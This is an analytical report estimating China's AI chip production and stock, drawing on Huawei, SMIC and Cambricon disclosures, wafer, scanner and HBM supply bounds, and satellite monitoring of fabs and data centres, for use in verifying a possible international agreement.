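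Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, which needed 500,000 dies. Its figures for 2025 add 1.4 million dies, for a total of 1.9 million over two years. If a quarter of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million dies could have supplied all of them, with nothing from SMIC. With a stockpile of 2 million, SMIC would have had to provide at least half a million. SMIC almost certainly made some Ascend dies in those years, but nobody can work out how many from the number of chips Huawei sold.

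Kessler and the private analysts could therefore all be roughly right. If SMIC could make 400,000 dies in 2025, enough for 200,000 910Cs, Huawei could have reached Epoch's 800,000 chips by taking another million dies from the stockpile, ignoring packaging losses. Rhodium Group explains the gap this way, and Epoch AI also suspects that the official figure covers only chips made entirely within China.

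Patel and colleagues reject this reconciliation. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which Huawei could not finish because it lacked memory. By their account, 200,000 is far too low even for SMIC's output alone. But their numbers are hard to reconcile. In the same article, they say Huawei would have produced 1.175 million chips with enough memory, which is fewer than the roughly 1.5 million that SMIC's dies would have been enough for.

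Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls at the White House and the State Department, leans towards the official figure. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he says the number of 910B dies made at SMIC is unknown, and that TSMC may have made more of them than people think. He also argues that Bloomberg's 300,000 supports the Commerce Department's 200,000, since the two are "in the same ballpark". That comparison is weak because Bloomberg's projections include dies Huawei already had in inventory, and the 300,000 leaves out the 910B.

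The confusion should fade as Huawei uses up its remaining TSMC dies and switches to the Ascend 950, whose dies come mostly from SMIC. Until then, a Chinese declaration would need to list separately the dies that Huawei has acquired but not yet packaged. Otherwise, Beijing could report every finished chip accurately and still omit enough dies to make a million more.

### What Huawei and SMIC disclose

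Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, but it publishes an annual report. The 2025 report gave revenue of 880.9 billion yuan and research spending of 192.3 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI HarmonyOS and auto momentum in 2015 annual report* (2026; "2015" should read "2025"). It also said that more than 36 million devices were running recent versions of Huawei's operating system. Huawei said its computing business was continuing to benefit from AI, but it does not disclose how many Ascend chips it sells. Analysts cannot estimate that number by dividing Huawei's revenue by the price of a chip, because the revenue also includes phones, network equipment and other products.

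Huawei now announces the performance of its chips years in advance, but it still does not disclose how many it makes. In September 2025 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, presented a three-year plan for the Ascend 950, 960 and 970, which Bloomberg described as a break with the company's habit of secrecy.

SMIC, a listed company, reports results every quarter but discloses less about its advanced production than it once did. This production uses FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that let foundries make smaller and more efficient circuits. CDRinfo reported that SMIC told investors its first FinFET process, at 14 nanometres, had contributed about 1 percent of wafer revenue in the fourth quarter of 2019. SMIC said in its annual report for 2020 that it had installed capacity for 15,000 FinFET wafers, presumably per month.

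SMIC stopped publishing FinFET's share of its sales in the second quarter of 2020, according to DigiTimes. In its results for the first quarter of 2022, it dropped the breakdown of revenue by process generation entirely. Since then, analysts have been unable to use its accounts to estimate its advanced wafer output, as they do for TSMC.

The first cut may have had an innocent explanation. Shilov's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* reports that the company combined 14-nanometre revenue with that of its older 28-nanometre process, apparently because the newer one was producing so little. This explanation fits 2022 less well, because TechInsights reported in July of that year that SMIC had been shipping 7-nanometre chips for bitcoin mining for about a year. SMIC had more advanced production to report than before, but also a good reason to keep quiet, because the United States was restricting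 its access to equipment.

The accounts that SMIC still publishes contain little information about Ascend chips. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent coming from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected. But his examples were power chips, specialty memory and controllers, which support AI processors or other parts of a server. An analyst who attributed all of that growth to Ascend chips would overestimate Ascend production.

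### Cambricon's exact count

Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, shows that a Chinese chip designer can be more open than Nvidia. Its annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), carries a clean audit opinion and a statement by the directors accepting legal liability for its accuracy. According to Epoch AI, the report lists 127,673 units made and 117,436 sold. The difference suggests that Cambricon added about 10,000 to its stock.

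Those totals cover all of the company's products, including small chips used outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates the number of small chips by dividing the revenue from them, 3.39 million yuan, by an estimated price of 471 yuan each. Subtracting the resulting 7,200 or so chips leaves 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI accelerator. The price is a guess based on the previous year's sales, but even if there were twice as many small chips, the accelerator count would fall by less than 7 percent.

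The computing power of Cambricon's chips is harder to estimate than its sales. Epoch AI uses a reported figure for 8-bit calculations to rate a Siyuan 590 at 0.26 H100e. At that rating, the chips sold in 2025 would total about 29,000 H100e. A slide attributed to the company's co-founder gives a figure for 16-bit calculations that would raise the rating to about 0.35 and the total by about a third. Even with an exact chip count, estimates in H100e can therefore vary widely if the designer does not publish full specifications.

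The report can also be used to check IDC's data. IDC put Cambricon's shipments at 116,000, within about 5 percent of Epoch's count of accelerators. This makes IDC's figure for Huawei slightly more credible. However, IDC may have adopted Cambricon's own number, and Huawei publishes nothing that IDC could have used in the same way.

Cambricon accounted for only 7 percent of the cards that IDC attributes to Chinese companies in 2025, and Huawei accounted for about half. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000 cards, more than twice as many as Cambricon, and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped 116,000. An exact count for the whole country would require similar figures from all of them. A stock exchange listing does not guarantee that a company will publish such figures, since SMIC was also listed when it cut back its reporting.

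### The ministry's capacity figures

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total for AI computing capacity, which the US government does not appear to do. The total was 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. The article does not give the numerical precision, and chips perform more calculations per second when the numbers are shorter. If the ministry counts 16-bit calculations, a common basis for such totals, an H100 provides about a thousandth of an exaflop, and China had roughly 1.9 million H100e. If it counts 8-bit calculations, China had half as many.

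Local governments publish figures too. China Daily (2026) reported that Guizhou, a southwestern province with many data centres, passed 150 exaflops in 2025, more than 90 percent of it for AI. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives 65.51 exaflops of AI capacity at the end of 2025. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives 60 exaflops of computing capacity of all kinds for the city. Together the three account for at most about a sixth of the national AI total. An outsider with figures from every province could check whether they add up to the ministry's number, provided that all of them count the same way.

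Local officials may have reason to report as much computing capacity as they can. Guizhou has set a target of 190 exaflops for 2026, and officials with a target to meet are likely to count partly built data centres if the rules allow it.

The national series also contains a jump that is hard to explain. The ministry put capacity at 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025 (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*) and at 1,590 exaflops for 2025 as a whole (China Daily, 2026). If the second figure describes the end of the year, China's capacity doubled in six months, adding the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s. Huawei produced only 530,000 H100 equivalents in all of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and Cambricon produced a small fraction of that.

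### Comparing the total with known supplies

At 16-bit precision, the ministry's 1,590 exaflops for 2025 is about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's research on smuggling implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own chipmakers by the end of 2025. Its median estimate for smuggled chips adds 0.66 million, for a total of 1.86 million. The ministry's figure is about 14 percent lower.

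The two figures are surprisingly close, given how differently they were produced. Subtracting the 1.2 million from the ministry's total would suggest that smugglers had brought in about 0.4 million H100e, but only if both figures were reliable. An error of 10 percent in the ministry's total would change that answer by 40 percent. The answer also falls well inside Epoch's range for smuggling, 0.29 to 1.6 million, so it would not rule out much of that range.

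The match may also be a coincidence, because the two totals cover different things and chips missing from each could happen to balance out. The ministry measures capacity in China, while Epoch adds up chips that China acquired, some of which may have been in warehouses or waiting for a data centre to open. The ministry may include older chips and weak cards that Epoch leaves out. Among Chinese designers, Epoch's sales data cover only Huawei and Cambricon, but IDC's figures imply that other Chinese companies shipped about 720,000 cards in 2025.

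The two figures would have differed much more in June. Subtracting Huawei's entire 2025 output, some of which was delivered before July, from Epoch's 1.86 million still leaves about 1.3 million H100e, while the ministry's June figure was equivalent to only 0.8 million. Chips smuggled or imported in the second half of the year could explain part of the gap, but closing it would take half a million H100e, and Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is not much higher than that. More likely, the ministry changed its definition or began to include data centres it had previously missed. If so, the December figures agree partly because the ministry changed what it counted.

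Even so, the ministry's series could be useful in a negotiation. Chinese officials publish it as evidence of progress, so they have little reason to understate it, whereas a government declaring its chips under a treaty limit might be tempted to underreport them. If Beijing declared a stock far below the capacity its ministry had announced, American negotiators could ask for an explanation without exposing any intelligence source.

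## Bounding Chinese output from wafers, lithography and memory

Outsiders who cannot count Huawei's chips can still estimate the parts available to make them. Every finished chip needs logic dies, memory and a place on a packaging line, so a shortage of any one of these limits the total. A production bound is the largest output that a known supply of one input could support, and the overall limit is the smallest of the bounds:

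maximum output = smallest of (logic bound, memory bound, packaging bound)

The scarcest input limits how many chips a country can finish. A country with dies for 3 million chips, memory for 1 million and packaging for 2 million could finish at most 1 million. This rule needs adjusting when a company sells models that use different parts. Huawei makes some chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and others probably without it, and an HBM shortage limits only the chips that use it.

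A bound also differs from a forecast. Forecasters use middle values for capacity and yield, but a negotiator who wants to know how many chips China could have hidden needs the highest values the evidence allows.

### Logic dies

The formula for logic is:

logic bound = W × 12 × D × Y ÷ n

W is the number of wafers a foundry processes each month, and multiplying by 12 gives the yearly figure. D is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, Y is the yield, and n is the number of dies in each finished chip.

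Huawei's Ascend 910C holds two dies of about 665 square millimetres. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has the area of 106 such dies, but rectangles fit badly at a round edge and only about 80 come out whole. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. With an assumed yield of 40 percent, the bound is:

45,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 8.6 million chips a year

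This upper limit is nearly six times the number of chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China could declare 1.5 million chips, secretly make another 5 million, and still be well below it.

The 40 percent yield is a guess, but it has some support. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a die works only if none of them hits it:

Y = e^(−d × A)

Here d is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die area in square centimetres. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, reported a defect density of about 0.14 for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, roughly double TSMC's, based on remarks from sources in China. For a 665 mm² die, this defect density gives a yield of 39 percent.

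Other evidence suggests lower yields. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives a yield of about 20 percent for Cambricon's chips, which SMIC also makes. In one illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's small phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 18 percent of 665 mm² dies would work. Yield also depends on what the customer will accept, since a partly faulty die can sometimes be used in a less powerful product.

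Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary even more than estimates of its yield. Sources told Nikkei that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that the bank UBS puts all Chinese capacity at 28 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. The 7-nanometre lines can be only part of that. Nikkei's figure is for output, while Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, so idle or unfinished lines may explain some of the gap.

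| Advanced wafers a month | Yield | 910C-type chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 40% | 8.6 million |
| 45,000 | 20% | 4.3 million |
| 20,000 | 40% | 3.8 million |
| 20,000 | 20% | 1.9 million |

Even the lowest of these is above Epoch's 1.5 million, but SMIC cannot use all of its advanced wafers for Huawei's AI chips because it also makes phone processors and Cambricon's chips. In 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that only a small share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend dies, because phone chips were smaller, had better yields and made more business sense.

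Huawei's newer chips use the wafers more efficiently. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer. At a defect density of 0.14, 57 percent would work, or 82 per wafer, compared with about 32 for the 910C.

Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If a fifth of them fail in packaging, SMIC would need to supply about 2,700 wafers a month, or 6 percent of 45,000. SMIC could then double Huawei's output, and outsiders would probably not notice the change in wafer use. With a yield of 20 percent, however, the same chips would take 7,800 wafers a month, about two-fifths of Nikkei's 20,000, and SMIC's other customers would be competing for the rest. Supply seems tight. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, from Tom's Hardware, says that Huawei's planned output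 of the 950PR will probably fall short of demand and that the chip's price has risen by about 20 percent.

A national bound would have to include more than SMIC. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7-nanometre chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is building its own fabs. The bound would also have to include any dies left from the TSMC stockpile, because SMIC's capacity did not limit their number.

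JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to finishing the package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Chips finished in 2026 would therefore have started as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026, when capacity was smaller. If Huawei finishes 1.5 million chips a year and each takes eight months, about a million are in production at any moment, and an inspector who counted only finished chips would miss them.

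### Imported scanners

Wafer capacity depends on lithography, in which a machine called a scanner projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer. China imports nearly all of its advanced scanners, so checking capacity against scanner supply relies much less on Chinese sources. The best scanners China can buy are immersion machines, which print finer detail by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The Dutch company ASML makes most of them. It also makes the more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, but the Netherlands does not allow their export to China.

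Each wafer returns to a scanner dozens of times, once for each exposure. The number of wafers that a group of scanners can process in a month is:

W = N × R × H × U ÷ E

N is the number of scanners, R is the number of exposures each makes per hour, H is the number of hours in a month (about 730), U is the share of time the scanners are running, and E is the number of exposures each wafer needs.

In 2023, Patel and colleagues heard that SMIC's first 7-nanometre fab would have 15 immersion scanners. They assumed 165 exposures an hour, half of what ASML claims for its latest model, and 60 exposures per wafer:

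15 × 165 × 730 × 1 ÷ 60 = 30,000 wafers a month

This matches the predicted output, but only because U is 1, meaning the scanners never stop. If the scanners ran 80 percent of the time, the fab could process 24,000 wafers. But only about 40 of the 60 layers are critical, and older machines could handle some of the others. With 40 exposures, ASML's claimed speed and no stoppages, the same 15 scanners could process 90,000 wafers. An outsider who knew exactly how many scanners the fab had would still be unsure of its capacity by a factor of nearly four.

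Sales records show roughly how many scanners China has bought. The US House Select Committee on the CCP obtained data from ASML and four other equipment makers. Its report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, puts China's share of ASML's immersion scanners at 26 percent in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. ASML shipped 129 of these machines worldwide in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, so about 90 went to China.

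At 165 exposures an hour, 80 percent uptime and 60 exposures per wafer, 90 scanners could process about 145,000 wafers a month. One year's scanner imports could therefore support more than three times the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC. By the logic formula, that many wafers would yield 28 million 910Cs a year.

In 2025 China kept buying DUV (deep ultraviolet) lithography systems, which include immersion scanners and simpler "dry" ones. TrendForce cites a figure of 95 imported that year. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* shows the company's worldwide DUV sales falling from 374 systems in 2024 to 279 in 2025, but describes its DUV business in China as stronger than the company had expected.

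Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2024 system sales also need to be read with care. Tom's Hardware reports 41 percent, while the House committee reports 59 percent. The lower figure is probably a share of revenue, because the machines China can buy are cheaper than EUV scanners.

The ceiling on output estimated from scanner imports is so high because it includes many scanners that went to factories making older chips or memory. The House committee found that Chinese orders for one model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for making older generations of chips. The same machine can make 7-nanometre chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) therefore proposes basing export controls on what a scanner can produce instead of what its buyer declares.

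The location of each scanner would be more useful for a count than the import total. If 40 machines were in fabs equipped for 7-nanometre production, for example, the ceiling would fall from 145,000 wafers a month to about 64,000. ASML maintains scanners in China and has a repair centre in Beijing, so it probably knows where most of them are. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8170, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion scanners in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The ban might reduce Chinese output, but it would also end ASML's regular contact with the fabs.

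Chinese-made scanners would not appear in import records, but there are still few of them. China plans to make five immersion machines in 2026, according to Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. SMIC's attempts to make denser chips without EUV would lower the ceiling on output, because SMIC has to print some layers in several passes. If the number of exposures per wafer rose from 60 to 80, the same scanners would process a quarter fewer wafers.

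### Packaging

The packaging bound is a rearrangement of the formula in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* for American-designed chips:

packaging bound = K × 12 × p × q

K is the number of packaging wafers a month, p is the number of chip packages that fit on each wafer, and q is the packaging yield. Outsiders lack figures for Huawei's packaging firms as detailed as those for TSMC, so they cannot calculate this bound with any confidence.

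If 20 packages fit on a wafer and 80 percent of them work, making 1.5 million chips a year would take about 7,800 packaging wafers a month. TSMC had about nine times that capacity at the end of 2025. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for decades, and Epoch AI regards packaging as one of China's strengths, so packaging capacity probably does not limit Huawei's output. Packaging yield still matters a great deal, because a failed package can destroy the memory attached to it.

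### The stockpile of foreign memory

For memory, the formula is:

memory bound = M × s × q ÷ m

M is the amount of usable HBM in gigabytes (GB), s is the share that goes to Huawei, q is the packaging yield, and m is the memory in each finished chip.

Most of the HBM in Huawei's recent chips came from a stockpile that Chinese companies built up before US export controls took effect. The Commerce Department announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. By their count, Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks in all, and other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

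Epoch AI uses this total to work out how many more 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026. It assumes that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei and 80 percent of packages work. It then subtracts the memory Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks × 16 GB | 208 million GB |
| Huawei's 80 percent share | 166.4 million GB |
| 300,000 910Bs × 64 GB | 19.2 million GB |
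| 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB | 78.1 million GB |
| Memory used for both, including failed packages (97.3 million ÷ 0.8) | 121.6 million GB |
| Memory left (166.4 million − 121.6 million) | 44.8 million GB |
| Memory needed per working 910C (128 ÷ 0.8) | 160 GB |
| Additional 910Cs (44.8 million ÷ 160) | 280,000 |

The result depends heavily on Huawei's assumed 80 percent share of the stockpile, for which Epoch offers little direct evidence. If Huawei had the whole stockpile, it would have 86.4 million GB of memory left, enough for 540,000 more 910Cs instead of 280,000. Packaging yield matters nearly as much. At an 80 percent share, the remaining memory would be enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs if the yield were 70 percent, and 410,000 if it were 90 percent.

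The answer is so sensitive because it is the difference between two large estimates. If Huawei used 10 percent less memory in 2024 and 2025 than Epoch estimates, the number of additional 910Cs would rise by 27 percent. Outsiders can therefore bound Huawei's output over the whole period more tightly than its output in any single year. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, the entire stockpile could have supported at most 1.3 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues give 1.6 million, dividing 13 million stacks by the eight in each chip and assuming no packaging losses.

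Samsung's sales records could be used to check the most important number in the calculation. Samsung made the memory stacks and is subject to South Korean law, so Beijing cannot withhold the company's shipment records. Those records would not show which Chinese companies ended up with the stacks or how many they have used.

Some published figures for the memory shortage seem to be attached to the wrong year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a lack of HBM would limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the SemiAnalysis article gives 805,000 for that year. The lower range is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, when it expected Huawei to depend on Chinese HBM.

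### Memory smuggled after the controls

Some foreign HBM still reached China after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues say that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached. The US rules restrict HBM sold separately, so attaching it to a chip offered a way around them. A buyer could presumably remove the memory and reuse it.

Epoch AI infers the amount from the monthly revenue that both companies publish. It treats revenue above their normal level as payment for smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and assigns 80 percent of the result to Huawei:

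Huawei's smuggled memory = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ price per GB × 0.8

By this method, memory smuggled in 2025 was enough for about 150,000 910Cs. Working backwards from that figure with a packaging yield of 80 percent gives excess revenue of roughly $450 million. The assumed price matters as much as the revenue. At $30 per GB, the same money would have bought memory for only 75,000 chips. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative and says it is better treated as a scenario.

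The method could overestimate smuggling, because a distributor's revenue can also rise when memory becomes more expensive or when the distributor finds new legitimate customers. It could also underestimate smuggling, because it would miss any smuggler that publishes no accounts. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the two companies' revenue had returned to normal and that this trade had probably stopped. Epoch nevertheless assumes enough smuggled HBM in 2026 for another 80,000 chips.

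A true upper bound on smuggled memory would be much higher. Micron put the world market for HBM at about $35 billion in 2025, and Epoch estimates that the four big American chip designers bought all but about 10 percent of it. At $15 per GB, the remaining $3.5 billion would buy enough memory for nearly 1.5 million 910Cs. Other legitimate buyers must have used some of that memory, but the published accounts cannot rule out far more smuggling than Epoch assumes.

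### Epoch's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI matches each type of memory to the chips that can use it. The stockpiled Samsung stacks are an older generation of HBM that suits the 910C. They do not fit the 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT, which has four positions for faster stacks of 24 GB each. That version needs newer HBM, either smuggled or made by the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC.

| Memory source | Chip | Chips in 2026 |
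|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Remaining Samsung stockpile | 910C | 280,000 |
| Stockpile saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | 910C | 150,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The HBM that CXMT and XMC make supports only 16 percent of these chips, and this figure also depends on assumptions about timing. CXMT was processing about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions reduce the estimate fourfold. Some adjustment is clearly necessary, because a production line that opens in December cannot supply chips for January. But if CXMT expanded several months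 earlier than expected, the number of 950DTs could rise well above 240,000.

Patel and colleagues reached a similar figure with a simpler method. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Epoch's wafer figures also come from SemiAnalysis.

The 950PR makes up half of Epoch's total, and the HBM bound probably does not apply to it. Huawei describes the chip's memory as HBM that it developed itself, but Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory common in phones. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, and in a purported photograph its memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei sells the chip for processing users' prompts, which depends less on fast memory than generating answers does.

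The shortage of HBM is itself a reason to believe Epoch. At 128 GB per chip and a packaging yield of 80 percent, 750,000 units of the 950PR would need 120 million GB of memory, about four times the Chinese HBM that Epoch assigns to the 950DT. Ordinary memory is far easier to find, since CXMT's total capacity is more than 250,000 wafers a month. At a cautious 1,000 GB per wafer, the 950PR would take about 4 percent of CXMT's yearly output.

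Memory therefore provides no useful limit on the 950PR, and neither does SMIC's capacity unless its yields are very poor. Epoch's figure of 750,000 is a production target reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch notes that its total of 1.5 million matches the number of chips the Wall Street Journal says Huawei expects to ship. But half of Epoch's total comes from Huawei's own plans, so the match is only partly independent confirmation.

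### How tight the memory bound is

HBM supply sets the tightest limit on production of the chips that use it. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of these chips in 2026, and more generous assumptions about two of its inputs still give less than twice that number. The table below shows the effect of assigning Huawei all of the HBM in Epoch's model, and then of also raising the packaging yield from 80 to 90 percent for every chip.

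| Source of HBM | Epoch's estimate | Huawei gets all of it | And 90 percent of packages work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung stockpile | 280,000 | 540,000 | 700,000 |
| Smuggled in 2025 | 150,000 | 190,000 | 210,000 |
| CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 310,000 | 350,000 |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Total | 750,000 | 1.14 million | 1.37 million |

The total of 1.37 million is only a partial upper bound, because it still relies on Epoch's figures for smuggling, past use of the stockpile and CXMT's expansion. Smuggling is the hardest of these to check. The size of the original stockpile is easier to check, because Samsung knows what it sold.

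Huawei's share of the HBM in China would hardly matter for a national count, because the rest went to Cambricon or other Chinese designers, and an agreement would count their chips too. Negotiators could start from all the HBM in China without guessing how Chinese companies divided it. They would need to convert the result into H100-equivalents with care, because the companies' chips use different amounts of memory for the same computing power.

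The 950PR is a more serious problem, because it accounts for about 43 percent of the computing power in Epoch's estimate for Huawei. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected a lack of HBM to cut Ascend production to about 300,000 chips in 2026 if smuggling stopped. They considered a switch to slower memory, but dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading AI models. Huawei appears to have made the switch anyway, and designed a chip for the work that slower memory can handle. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is now five times that forecast, and the 950PR accounts for more than half of the difference.

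## What satellites and intelligence agencies can see on each side

Estimates of Chinese chip production would be much more precise if outsiders knew which plants held the imported scanners and what those plants were making. Satellite images can show where a plant is, how large it is and when it was built. Finding out what happens inside usually takes a human source, a stolen document or one of the plant's products.

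### Chip plants from above

In spring 2025 the Financial Times identified three new chip plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen, from satellite images, visits to the site and sources close to the manufacturers. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reproduced Planet Labs images from 2022 and April 2025 that show the site before and after construction. The Financial Times concluded that Huawei ran one of the plants and would make 7-nanometre phone and Ascend chips there. It linked the other two to the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure, start-ups with close ties to Huawei.

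The images could date the buildings and measure them. The newspaper depended on people for the rest, and accounts differ. heise online understood that Huawei's plant was already operating. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line in First Shot at Making* (2025), drawing on the same investigation, put full operation at least a year away because Huawei planned to use untested Chinese equipment. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, cite sources who thought the supposed Huawei plant probably belonged to SwaySure. If so, the plant makes memory, and anyone who included it in China's supply of logic dies overstated that supply.

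Ownership is even harder to establish. Tsai and Li describe 11 fabs that industry sources attribute to Huawei, run by seven companies that do not publicly acknowledge the connection. According to Sinocities' *China's Chip Cities*, the Chinese corporate registry lists a Shenzhen municipal investment company as SiCarrier's sole owner, while the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as an alias for SiCarrier. A national count could be made without knowing who owns each plant, but it would require knowing what each plant makes.

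Neighbouring plants cause a related problem. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between buildings. One fab was under US trade restrictions because it made advanced chips, while the other could import equipment freely because it officially made older ones. The paper also uses satellite images to show that a company free to import tools was building across the street from a restricted maker of advanced logic chips. Its inference that the neighbours share equipment is plausible, but the images show only that sharing would be easy.

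Satellites cannot measure yield, the share of chips that work, even though a higher yield could double SMIC's output without any visible change to the plant. Measuring heat and power use would hardly help, because a fab has to keep its air clean and its pumps running regardless of what it makes or how many of the chips work.

### Data centres from above

Data centres are easier to assess from satellite images, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres across, show land clearing and new roofs. Counting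 the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

A series of images can also be used to check a builder's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and work that might be the steel was still under way in August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures". The same method could be used to check a government's declaration that a data centre was finished or unfinished.

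Images taken before the roof goes on may show how the racks will be laid out. Once the roof is on, analysts have to rely on indirect signs. At the site Epoch AI calls *Alibaba Zhangbei*, in northern China, snow had settled in the fan holes of some cooling units in December 2025. Warm air from working units would have melted it, so Epoch inferred that those units were idle. Thermal cameras could make such judgments less dependent on the weather. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, records heat with pixels 3.5 metres across, fine enough to pick out individual buildings.

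Deliveries are a poor guide to the number of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that satellites could spot computing equipment being moved. But a lorry at a loading bay might be carrying servers, cables or furniture, and a satellite that passes once a day will miss most lorries. Some data centres are hard to assess from above even when they are running. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one such building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

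This kind of monitoring depends on knowing where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images badly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and Epoch AI discovers many of its sites through news stories and company announcements. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are American. Much of the remaining capacity probably goes unnoticed because it sits in ordinary data centres too small to attract attention, but a government hiding chips would try to put them in the same kind of place.

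Wasil and colleagues mention that a government could also hide the heat by building underground or using cooling systems that discharge into a large body of water. But more contractors would have to know about a more elaborate disguise.

### From cooling units to chips

For a visible site, Epoch AI first estimates how much power the computing equipment can use, called IT power, and then how many chips that power could run:

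IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads for servers and other equipment)

Epoch estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), within 1 percent of the figure implied by a permit. The method fails badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch now thinks about 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

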